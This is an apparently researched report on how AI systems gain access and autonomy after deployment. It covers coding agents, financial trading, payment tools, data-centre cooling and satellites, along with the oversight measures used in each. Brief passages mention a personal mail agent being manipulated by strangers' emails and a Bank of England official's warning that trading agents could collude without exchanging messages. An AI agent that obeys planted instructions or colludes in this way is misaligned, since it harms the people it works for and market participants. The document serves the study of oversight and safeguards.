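A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), gives some reason to think that what users already know matters. A model rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. Claude took about five actions per instruction in typical novice sessions, compared with 12 in expert sessions. The gap appeared within every kind of work. An accountant who knows how a set of accounts should balance can count as an expert on the first day with Claude Code, and may give it long jobs from then on.

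Anthropic's record of its own staff comes closest to following one group over time. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Although the company was also hiring and changing its models during those months, this is better evidence than the comparison of new and experienced customers, because many of the same people must have been there throughout. However, the record concerns autonomy and doesn't show whether staff connected Claude to anything new.

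### When the seller changes the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that on most plans an automated check would, by default, review Claude's actions, letting safe ones proceed and blocking risky ones, instead of asking the user about each. The change applied to new sessions from 14 August 2026, according to the programmer Simon Willison. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps. Administrators of large business accounts would get an email before their organisations were switched over.

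For customers who had never changed the settings, this gave an existing product more autonomy but no access to additional files or accounts. It is better documented than any widening in the usage statistics, because the date, the decision and the company responsible are known. Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, reports that in its own tests the automated check caught more dangerous commands than people did. If that holds in ordinary use, the change may have made the product safer as well as more autonomous.

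Cursor, another maker of coding tools, has a similar automated reviewer. The company reports that the reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it examines, and that only about 7% of conversations in this mode lead to an interruption. Once products work this way by default, the share of sessions that run without manual approval is no longer a good measure of how much users trust them.

### A wider range of work

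The later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session and labelled it with the one activity that best described it. Anthropic checked these labels against automatic records, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code did contain code changes.

| Activity | October 2025 | April 2026 |
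|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% of sessions | 19% |
| Operating software | 14% | 21% |
| Writing documents and analysing data | About 10% | About 20% |

Customers were using a product sold for programming to do a wider range of jobs. Operating software often needs more access than repairing code in a folder, because it includes installing programs on live systems, running them and watching for faults. Writing a report may need less. The study doesn't record which accounts or machines Claude could use, so the net effect on access is uncertain.

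It also doesn't show that individual customers widened their use. The sample averages fewer than two sessions per person, and the mix of users was changing. Management, sales and law grew fastest among occupations outside software. A lawyer who joined to search contracts would add to the range of work even if no programmer changed habits.

Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Anthropic reports only averages for the whole period, so these figures don't show whether control was shifting.

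### What developers of business agents report

Anthropic's records come mostly from people using a tool for their own work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on reports from people who build agents for others to use. It includes 306 survey responses, 86 of which described agents already in use or in a pilot, and interviews with 20 development teams.

Of the 60 deployed systems with answers to the question about steps, 68% took no more than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Most of the teams interviewed had also fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Another writes bug reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Only one of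 the 20 agents could explore freely, and it worked in a closed test environment.

Developers chose these limits because they couldn't otherwise make the agents reliable enough. Pan and colleagues found that research prototypes ran for many more steps than deployed agents. They interpret this as a sign that teams reduce autonomy as they move towards deployment, which would be the opposite of widening. But the prototypes and the deployed agents were different systems, so the gap may instead exist because ambitious prototypes fail to reach customers.

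Limiting the number of steps an agent can take doesn't limit its access to data. About 69% of the deployed agents retrieved confidential data, and an agent can do a lot of harm in one step by sending that data to the wrong person. The survey collected only one round of answers, between July and October 2025, so it can't show whether the limits later loosened. Many respondents came through events and courses connected with the University of California, Berkeley. Some teams first released agents to their own employees, where mistakes do less harm, which suggests that they at least expected to add users later.

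These results are consistent with the rise in action tools, because an agent can edit a file as its third step and then wait for approval. Many of the downloads probably come from programmers experimenting on their own computers, while most of the survey's agents served a company's employees or customers.

McKinsey's finding that more large firms are scaling agents also doesn't show whether deployed systems are being given more access, because it counts firms rather than measuring what each firm's agents can access.

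### What the AI Agent Index covers

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents and correspondence with developers to describe 30 prominent agents. It rates their autonomy on a scale from level 1, where the user makes the decisions, to level 5, where the user only watches.

Chat assistants mostly operated at levels 1 to 3, and browser agents at 4 or 5. Business agents were at levels 1 or 2 while people designed them, but often at 3 to 5 once deployed. These two ratings describe different activities, so the increase does not show that the agents gained capabilities or access after deployment. An employee who builds a workflow with an AI's help chooses the triggers and limits at each stage. The finished agent then starts by itself whenever an email arrives, as its designer intended.

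A product's documented defaults can differ from what happens in use. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, requires approval by default when a customer creates an agent, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the products, and only four of the 30 companies sent substantial comments on their entries.

The AI Agent Index website lists rising autonomy among its main findings. But the Index changed its rules for choosing agents after the 2024 edition, so comparing the two editions wouldn't show whether the same agents had changed. The new rules also exclude agents that can do only one kind of work, such as legal analysis, and these are the most relevant to whether narrow AI gains wider capabilities or access. Claude Code qualifies despite its reputation as a coding tool, because it can do general tasks by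 writing code.

The index does identify a few products that gained capabilities after launch. ChatGPT and the search service Perplexity both launched in 2022 and later added the ability to take actions. Twenty of the 30 agents now support MCP, a protocol that didn't exist when those two products launched. ChatGPT and Perplexity were both broad from the beginning, so they show that companies add connections to successful products, but not that companies add them to narrow ones.

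### Personal agents such as OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to their messages, mail and files, became popular in early 2026. Staufer and colleagues mention it as a source of new attention and concern, but they chose the agents in their index based on the situation at the end of 2025.

The person who gives a personal agent access also benefits from it and often suffers if something goes wrong. There is usually no security team to ask why a mail assistant needs to open tax records. Someone might install OpenClaw to sort newsletters, let it answer invitations a month later, and then give it a folder of documents to improve its answers. Each addition is useful, but an agent that reads strangers' emails and can also open private files is vulnerable to the kind of manipulation that threatened the grain firm's forecaster.

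The access claim predicts this pattern, but nobody knows how common it is. The settings are stored on many private computers, so no company has a full set of records like Anthropic's. Many owners may connect everything on the first day, while others may connect one account and never open the program again.

### Following the same systems

Each of these studies would need a different kind of evidence to show that individual systems had changed.

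| Source | What it measures | What would show change in the same systems |
|---|---|---|
| Stein | Access, from downloads | The saved code history of each server |
| Anthropic, on autonomy | Approvals, interruptions and length of turns | The same users' settings in their first and later sessions |
| Anthropic, on coding | The range of work | The same people's sessions in October and April |
| Pan and colleagues | Steps and limits, from developers' answers | A second survey of the same teams |
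| Staufer and colleagues | Access and autonomy, from public documents | The same 30 products under the same rules |

The first of these would be fairly easy, because GitHub keeps the earlier versions of public projects, and Stein already searched those histories for signs that AI had helped write the code. A researcher could search them again for the date each server gained its first action tool. That would show how often servers add the ability to act, though a deployer might not install the new version or switch the new tool on.

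To test properly whether deployed systems gain access over time, a researcher would have to recruit deployers when they first install a system and record its intended job. Every month the researcher would record what the system could read, what it could change, which actions needed approval, and who had requested each change to these permissions. The list of connections would come from the deployer's security records, since managers may not remember what they approved. The study would also have to keep counting systems that their owners shut down. Otherwise a firm that withdrew its agent after an accident would drop out of the results, making increases in access look more common than they were.

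Suppose the researcher followed 200 systems for three years, and 60 of them could change data at the start. By the end, 70 more had gained the ability and 20 had lost it, leaving 110. Two ordinary surveys, one at the start and one at the end, would show the rise from 30% to 55% but not the 20 losses. The researcher could also check why each of the 70 systems gained access. If the firm had openly enlarged the system's job in 50 of those cases, only the other 20 gains would support the claim that systems get more access than their purpose requires.

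Companies that sell monitoring software may already hold some of the data. For example, Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines records of Claude Code use with productivity measures from GitHub. Such a company could follow the same customers from month to month, but it would need to record permissions as well as activity. MCP came out in November 2024, so nobody could have three full years of data on agents connected through it before November 2027.

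## How does AI get connected to financial markets?

Brokers' programs have sent orders to exchanges for decades without a person approving each one. A company that wants its forecasting model to trade therefore has little left to build. It mostly has to decide how much the model may do once connected.

### From a forecast to a choice of trades

The grain firm from the earlier examples could move its wheat forecaster towards the market in four stages.

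| Stage | What the firm gains | Who approves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Better information | An analyst decides whether to use it | Traders rely on a wrong number |
| Suggested order | Less work, and trades that follow the forecast consistently | A trader approves each order | The trader starts approving out of habit |
| Execution within limits | Trades within seconds, at any hour | A manager sets the limits in advance | A fault repeats faster than staff can stop it |
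| Discretion over what to trade | Profits from trades nobody at the firm had thought of | Senior managers approve a goal and a budget | The system meets the goal in a way the firm would have forbidden |

A suggested order adds little information to a forecast, but it may fall under a different law. Nikhil Rathi, who runs the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that financial regulation covers individual recommendations but not tools that offer general information. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that he thought this boundary might eventually have to move, but saw that as a question for Parliament. The boundary matters more to a company that sells forecasts to the public than to a firm trading with its own money.

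At the third stage, much depends on what the limits cover. Suppose the grain firm caps each order at $100,000 but sets no daily total. A fault that sent one $100,000 order a second would buy $270 million of wheat in 45 minutes, and every order would pass the check.

Once a system chooses its own trades, it can lose money without any fault in the software. Its price forecasts may be wrong, as happened when the property website Zillow bought houses using a model's forecasts. It may also find a profitable but illegal strategy. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November 2026 that trading agents could collude. Two agents might each learn that they earn more when neither undercuts the other, even if they never exchange a message.

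Ordinary trading software reached the third stage long ago. Language-model agents mainly make the fourth stage easier to reach because, as Stein points out, they can devise new strategies and adapt them, while older execution software does a narrower job.

### Knight Capital's unused code

One of the best-documented failures of automatic execution involved no machine learning. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings.

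Knight used a program called a router to split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and send them to exchanges. For example, the router might split a parent order of 1,000 shares into ten child orders of 100. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded so far and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on the router's servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step earlier in the router's program, which left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was complete. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the change, and the mistake did no harm for seven years.

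In July 2012 Knight prepared to join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Its engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. They installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The flag would now activate the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. The exchange's programme opened on 1 August.

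- **8:01 a.m.** A Knight system began sending staff automatic emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
- **9:30 a.m.** The market opened, and the eighth server began sending child orders without stopping. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced the limit. The account also held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where these came from.
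- **The next 45 minutes.** Technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused Power Peg to run on those servers too.

The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $10 million for each minute of the fault. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they should have and some got better ones.

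Knight also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what it had already lost. Unlike the grain firm in the earlier example, Knight bore much of the cost of its own failure, yet it still hadn't paid for some very cheap precautions.

Gwern treats Knight as an example of a business too fast for people to supervise. That is true of the 45 minutes, but the SEC's findings suggest that Knight lacked checks that didn't require people to keep up with its trading. During those minutes it lacked automatic controls, such as a comparison of the orders entering and leaving the router, or a block on new orders once the firm's total exposure passed a limit. The most useful human check would have been for a second technician to review the installation in late July, which would have taken little time and delayed no trades.

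Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether similar errors could happen in its other systems.

Knight's router had permission to trade, so any code inside it could use that permission, including code that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier. The router wasn't AI in the modern sense, and nothing in it learned or planned, but an AI system could gain access in the same way. If the grain firm stopped using its forecaster to place orders but left the brokerage login in place, a later version of the model could inherit the login.

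### The US market-access rule

A rule meant to prevent such failures was already in force. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange and requires them to have controls that

- block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit;
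- block orders whose price or size looks like a mistake, and apparent duplicates;
- ensure that the broker follows the other regulations that apply to its trading.

The broker must also review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

The rule covers a broker's own trades, trades it makes for customers, and orders that customers send to the market under the broker's identity. It applies whether a person or an AI agent chose the trade. If the grain firm's agent bought shares through a US broker, the broker's limits would apply even if the firm had set none of its own. Separate US rules cover wheat futures. The European Union also requires firms that use trading algorithms to have pre-trade limits and a "kill" function that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

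Knight's compliance staff had concluded in 2011 that the firm satisfied the rule, mainly by listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked. They didn't consider what would happen if the router failed. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and didn't notice that the rule required more.

Even a broker that follows the rule can only block orders that are too large, look mistaken or break a regulation. It can't tell whether a trade is wise, and it sees only the orders that pass through its own systems.

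### The flash crash of May 2010

Automated systems can also cause trouble together when none of them is faulty. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. According to a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission that September, a large investor had started a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures in an already nervous market. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

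High-frequency trading firms bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. The reselling raised trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover.

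The futures exchange disputed how much the selling program mattered, and US prosecutors later charged a London trader, saying his fake orders had contributed. The programs involved weren't modern AI and followed rules that people had written. The lesson for AI agents is that checking each firm's orders can miss a feedback loop between firms, but even a very short market-wide pause may break one.

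### How much AI does on its own in finance today

A bank can use AI without letting it make decisions, or let it make some decisions while a person reviews the important ones. The newest British evidence comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey with the FCA. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI in some form. The 105 firms that answered a fuller set of questions were asked what their AI agents could do.

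| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, so that certain actions need a person's approval | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can have several kinds of agent. About two of the 105 firms that answered (2%) had agents with broad autonomy. But an agent that acts within preset rules, as Knight's router did, may not need approval for each action, so the share of firms whose agents sometimes act without review could be much higher than 2%.

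Most of these agents helped staff with office work or programming. For sensitive activities such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers, the share never rose above 9%, even counting plans for the next year. This suggests that most of these firms have kept their agents away from the market.

The figures count firms rather than money. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the ten respondents with the most AI had 43% of the AI systems reported and 62% of those that firms considered highly important. One large bank letting an agent trade could matter more than fifty small insurers doing the same.

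The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that in the previous survey, in 2024, 2% of uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions and 55% involved some automated decision-making. The later survey also produced a figure of 2%, but it counted firms with a certain kind of agent rather than uses of AI, so the matching figures don't show that autonomy stayed the same. The rise in firms using AI, from 75% to 86%, is also uncertain because the mix of respondents changed.

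International evidence is less detailed. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) among its partners, found that 81% of surveyed financial firms were adopting AI at some level. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* cites another Cambridge finding, that 52% of finance firms were using agents. Neither figure measures how many firms let AI make final decisions.

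The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that AI featured in 19% of patent applications for algorithmic trading in 2017, and in over half each year since 2020. These applications show what firms hope to build, and many never lead to products. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, a body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, called for tighter safeguards on AI agents because they are harder for people to oversee, as CNA also reports.

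### Counting payment tools

Surveys of firms are slow and miss people who connect an agent to their own money. As part of a study of public MCP tools, Stein tested a faster method with the UK's financial authorities, which was to count the public servers that let an agent make payments. The count rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

The number of payment servers grew nearly 34-fold in 13 months. Over the same period, the number of public tools of every kind grew about 36-fold, from around 4,900 to 177,000. Payment servers therefore seem to have grown about as fast as public tools overall, though the comparison is rough because one count is of servers and the other is of tools.

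An AI model sorted the servers into levels of what Stein calls payment autonomy. At level 1, an agent can only read payment information, such as an account's history. At level 2, it can create a payment request or link, and at level 3, it can pay through a company such as Stripe or PayPal. At level 4, it can pay directly, usually by sending cryptocurrency. Six people checked the sorting and agreed with the model 83% of the time.

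The levels describe access more than autonomy, since an owner can require approval for payments at level 3 or level 4. The difference between the two levels still matters because a payment company can refuse or sometimes reverse a suspicious payment, while a cryptocurrency transfer is usually final. Stein found a trend towards cryptocurrency tools.

The count also leaves out some of the broadest access. One example in the study's sorting instructions is Desktop Commander, which lets an agent control a whole computer. It scores 0 for payments because its makers didn't design it to make payments, but an agent using it could still pay on any website where its owner had logged in and saved a card.

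The method's main advantage for regulators is early notice. A tool for using a wallet from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and an official version followed in April. Coinbase announced a wallet for agents on its website in mid-2025, and Stein notes that industry surveys had not yet captured such wallets. Regulators can use these early signs to choose which companies to question, but they would need the companies' own records to learn how much money agents move.

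### Accounts that agents can use

Some brokers and payment networks have themselves given AI agents access to accounts, usually with restrictions. In 2025 the American broker Alpaca released an MCP server that lets an AI agent place orders for shares and options, using a practice account by default. The Indian broker Zerodha launched a hosted service that let an AI assistant read a customer's portfolio but not place orders, so the assistant could suggest a trade but the customer had to make it.

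Mastercard and Visa announced services for AI agents in April 2025. Both replace the card number with a token, a substitute credential that the network can link to a particular agent. Visa said cardholders would be able to set spending limits and conditions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced that September, uses digitally signed records of what the buyer has authorised. A buyer who is present signs for a specific basket of goods, while one who wants the agent to buy later signs instructions, which can include a maximum price.

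If a user tells an agent to spend no more than $200, it may still spend more, but if the card network enforces the limit, a $201 payment fails whatever the model does. But the network can't check whether the agent bought the right thing for $199, and a token protects only the payments that use it.

British regulators have said that a company remains responsible for an AI agent it deploys, however autonomously the agent acts. Legal 500 reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans a framework for agents in finance, covering how an agent proves its identity and what authority its owner has given it. Firms have applied to test several agent payment systems with the FCA, so the first products may launch before some of the rules are in place.

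### Many firms, few models

Access limits apply to one firm or account at a time, so they give little protection if many agents make the same mistake at once. According to Lewis Silkin, the three largest suppliers of AI models through online connections accounted for 54% of the relationships firms reported in the British survey.

Suppose 100 firms have trading agents, and on a day of confusing news each agent has a 10% chance of misreading it and selling. If the mistakes are independent, about 10 firms sell, and the chance that 33 or more do is far below one in a million. If all the firms use the same model, there is a 10% chance that it misreads the news and all 100 sell. If the firms are split almost equally among three models that err independently, the chance that at least 33 sell is 1 − 0.9³, or roughly 27%. The average number of firms selling is 10 in all three cases, so a regulator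 who looked only at the average would miss the risk of many firms selling at once.

Real firms would differ more than this. They give their agents different instructions and data, and start with different investments, so the same model may lead one firm to sell and another to buy. Using different models may not fully solve the problem, since developers train them on much of the same text. The 54% covers every use of the models, very little of which is trading.

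Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June 2026 that firms mostly used autonomous AI in trading for lower-risk tasks such as research. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that she thought this could change quickly. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding, where many agents trade the same way at once.

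A shared supplier creates risks besides herding. Stein warns that one faulty update could reach every agent built on a model, including agents that had worked well for months. An outage could also remove many buyers and sellers from a market at once. Lewis Silkin notes that many firms considered their cloud suppliers hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

Officials disagree somewhat about whether this needs new rules. Breeden argued that people can't realistically approve everything agents do, and said the Bank of England was considering safeguards that would limit or stop trading across a whole market. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that some regulated firms had made a similar point about human approval at meetings in late 2025, but that most saw no need yet for detailed rules specific to AI. Hall, in his November speech, compared agents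 to human employees whose interests differ from their employer's, and didn't call for new regulation.

Hall's comparison works well for a single firm, which can limit an agent's authority much as it limits a junior trader's, but less well for herding, because the market could still fall even if every firm supervised its own agent properly. A market-wide stop would address that, but it would also keep people who urgently needed to sell from doing so, so officials would have to decide in advance what should trigger it. Stein suggests tracking agents' share of all transactions and how closely their trades move together, which an exchange could measure only if agents' orders were labeled.

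## How does AI get connected to satellites, power and medicine?

Machines outside finance have also long run without step-by-step approval. Thermostats switch boilers on and autopilots hold aircraft level by following fixed rules. An organisation that adds AI to such equipment usually has to decide whether the AI may change settings itself or only suggest them to staff. Google faced this choice with its data centre cooling, and it has published more about what it did than most companies.

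### Google's data-centre cooling

Servers give off a lot of heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers carry out of the building. Staff control this equipment through setpoints, which are target values such as the temperature of the chilled water. There are too many combinations of setpoints to try them all. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, the engineer who led the project, gives the example of ten machines with ten possible settings each, which can run in 10 billion ways. A real data centre has many more machines and settings.

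The first version of DeepMind's system for cooling Google's data centres only recommended settings, which operators reviewed and entered by hand. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, explain that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on records from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted how efficiently the building would use energy. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could avoid recommending settings that would exceed the building's limits. The company reported a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling.

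The operators wanted to stop entering the settings themselves. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they told the developers they had learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the load over more machines, but that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. In the interview, Gao recalls that they got tired of checking their email every 15 minutes for the next instruction. He says Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Joe Kava, who ran Google's data centres, then decided to automate the whole process. Gao now sells similar systems, so he has a reason to present the story favourably, but the 2018 post gives the same motive.

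Gwern's argument about tools and agents predicts something close to this. A busy person had to answer the software many times a day, and their part of the job had become mostly typing. The request came from the people whose work the AI was taking over.

By August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly at several data centres. Every five minutes it reads the sensors, predicts the effect of many possible actions on energy use, and picks the one that should use the least energy within the safety limits. It sends that action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.

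Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Besides the double check, the AI discards any action it has little confidence in, and the software monitors the result continuously. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, smoothly enough to avoid jolting the equipment. The cloud software and the building communicate constantly. The older rules remain available as a backup, and an operator can override the AI or switch it off at any time.

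Google also limited the AI to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result. In the same post that announced the AI's initial access, Google said it would widen this range as the technology matured.

The reported saving rose from 12% at the launch of direct control to about 30% nine months later, while the training data grew from about 12 million examples to over 80 million. The 40% figure from 2016 is for total cooling energy during the pilot, while the 30% figure from 2018 is for energy per unit of cooling, compared with each site's past performance, so the lower figure doesn't mean that direct control did worse than advice. Both figures come from the company. A comparison with past performance also can't fully separate the AI's effect from changes in the equipment or the weather.

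### Cooling other people's buildings

DeepMind and Google later tested the approach more rigorously, outside their own data centres. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials with Trane, a maker of cooling equipment and controls, at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's ordinary rules ran the chillers on alternate days. The researchers compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand, and left out the two hours after each handover. Cooling used 9% less energy under the AI at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned its rules before the trial, so the AI might save more in a building where the rules had not been tuned.

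Preparing the buildings took a lot of work. The facility managers could recognise a bad situation but had never needed to write down everything that made it bad. The team ended up with 59 limits on the AI's actions and 24 on the conditions it had to maintain. Some of the limits conflicted, leaving no action allowed, and the staff had to work out which ones they needed. The researchers also chose not to let the AI set the order in which the chillers were rotated, because the effects of that choice last for weeks.

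The trial gives some support to the argument that AI learns better if it can act. The old rules had used many of the same settings all year, so networks trained on that year's records often ignored the settings and based their predictions on conditions such as the weather. Those predictions were accurate for the past but didn't help in choosing the next settings. Once the AI ran the chillers, it produced more varied data, partly because it sometimes tried settings whose effects were uncertain. The team retrained it every day and preferred data from the days when it was in control.

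So these weights changed after deployment, unlike those of most products. But every update trained the networks to predict energy use and building conditions, and they could output nothing else. The system got better at cooling buildings but no closer to doing any other job.

The Google system is harder to classify. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the two Trane trials as reinforcement learning, but does not count the data centres without a primary source showing that Google used reinforcement learning there instead of ordinary predictive control. Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres, which is good evidence but not a full description. The survey also notes that two field experiments are not a broad, lasting rollout.

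Gao and two colleagues left to found Phaidra in 2019. The company has raised $120 million and employs about 90 people, according to GeekWire. Gao says Merck has used Phaidra's system to control cooling at a large vaccine factory in Pennsylvania for over two years, and that a trial at one plant cut energy use by 16%. Phaidra's *Liquid Cooling Agent* describes a newer product for AI data centres, tested with Nvidia and others, which the company says reduced temperature spikes of 5–6°C to about 1°C. Nobody independent seems to have checked the energy savings or the temperature reduction.

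Phaidra's software sends instructions to a building's existing control system. Gao doesn't want AI to control everything. He thinks fixed rules are fine for about 90% of the work, and that letting AI decide how fast a valve opens would be a terrible use of it.

### Four jobs for AI on satellites

A satellite operator can use AI to read images, plan observations, manage communications or steer the spacecraft. AI could do much more damage in some of these jobs than in others, so readers can't learn much about the risk from a headline about "AI in satellites".

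Reading satellite images needs the least access. The European Space Agency launched Φ-sat-1 in September 2020 with a neural network on board that picked out images too cloudy to be worth sending to the ground, so a mistake would only lose a photograph. Many programmes, including Project Maven, use AI on the ground to find objects in satellite images, which requires no connection to the satellite.

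In July 2025 NASA described a test in which AI helped to plan a satellite's observations. The satellite, about the size of a briefcase, tilted forward to photograph the area it was about to pass over. Its software found the clouds in the picture and chose where to point the camera for a clear view, all within about 90 seconds. A controller on the ground could hardly have received the picture and replied in that time.

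NASA had used the idea much earlier on its Earth Observing-1 satellite. Starting in 2003, onboard software looked for events such as volcanic eruptions and changed the camera's schedule to photograph them again. The software began as an experiment, then became the satellite's normal way of planning and remained so until the mission ended in 2017. Its role grew after deployment, although its task stayed the same.

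AI's role in communications is harder to judge from outside. In a test reported in 2018, researchers from NASA and two universities used neural networks to choose radio settings for a link between the International Space Station and the ground. Managing a commercial network is a larger job. Outside researchers found in 2023 that SpaceX's Starlink reassigns each customer's dish to a satellite about every 15 seconds. Nobody could approve all those changes, but a conventional scheduling program can make them, and outsiders can't tell from measurements taken at customers' dishes whether SpaceX uses a learned model.

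### The Würzburg satellite

To steer a satellite, an AI needs access to the spacecraft's machinery. On 30 October 2025, a team at the University of Würzburg in Germany let a neural network turn InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first successful test in orbit of an AI attitude controller, which controls the direction a satellite points. An earlier European project had planned something similar but used full AI control only in simulations and ground tests.

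The satellite turns by speeding up small wheels inside its body, which makes it rotate in the opposite direction to the wheels. Once a second, the network receives measurements of the satellite's rotation, the wheel speeds and the remaining error, and outputs a command for each of the three wheels. It learned by trial and error in a simulator. The team varied the simulated satellite's weight distribution and other properties during training so that the network wouldn't depend on the simulation being exactly right.

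In the first test, the satellite came within one degree of its target on every axis after 114 seconds and stayed there for the remaining four and a half minutes of the recording. The network worked despite some faults missing from the simulation, such as wheels that took up to 20 seconds to start. But InnoCube can't accurately measure its absolute direction, so the team used motion sensors to measure each turn from an assumed starting position. The test therefore showed that the satellite could turn by the right amount, but it didn't show that the satellite could point a telescope at a star.

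A separate program called the Safety Cage supervised the network. It limited the wheels to 1,500 revolutions a minute, less than a tenth of the maximum in the simulator. If the satellite rotated faster than 20 degrees a second, the program would switch the network off and leave the satellite drifting until an operator reset it. InnoCube can drift safely because its solar panels produce enough power while it tumbles. The older, conventional controller remained the default.

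The researchers expanded the network's access in small, recorded steps. At first they could only run tests live, during radio contact with the satellite that lasted up to 12 minutes. Later they could send a list of commands and let the network run unsupervised for up to 15 minutes. They tightened the limits before the first test and then relaxed some of them, for example by raising the top wheel speed from 1,000 to 1,500 revolutions a minute. They also retrained the network to account for the new limits. The University of Würzburg had announced earlier that the experiment would start only after the satellite had met its main objectives, so losing the satellite would have mattered less.

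The network takes up about 105 kilobytes, less than many photographs. It can't read an email or plan a mission, and a longer time limit wouldn't change that. The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) presents the test as a step towards spacecraft that operate on their own far from Earth, but such a spacecraft would need many other systems.

### Claude and the Mars rover

The opposite happened with NASA's Perseverance rover, where a very broad model had almost no access. People normally plan the rover's drives by marking waypoints on images of the ground, because a radio signal can take about 20 minutes to reach Mars. For two drives in December 2025, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had Claude choose the waypoints.

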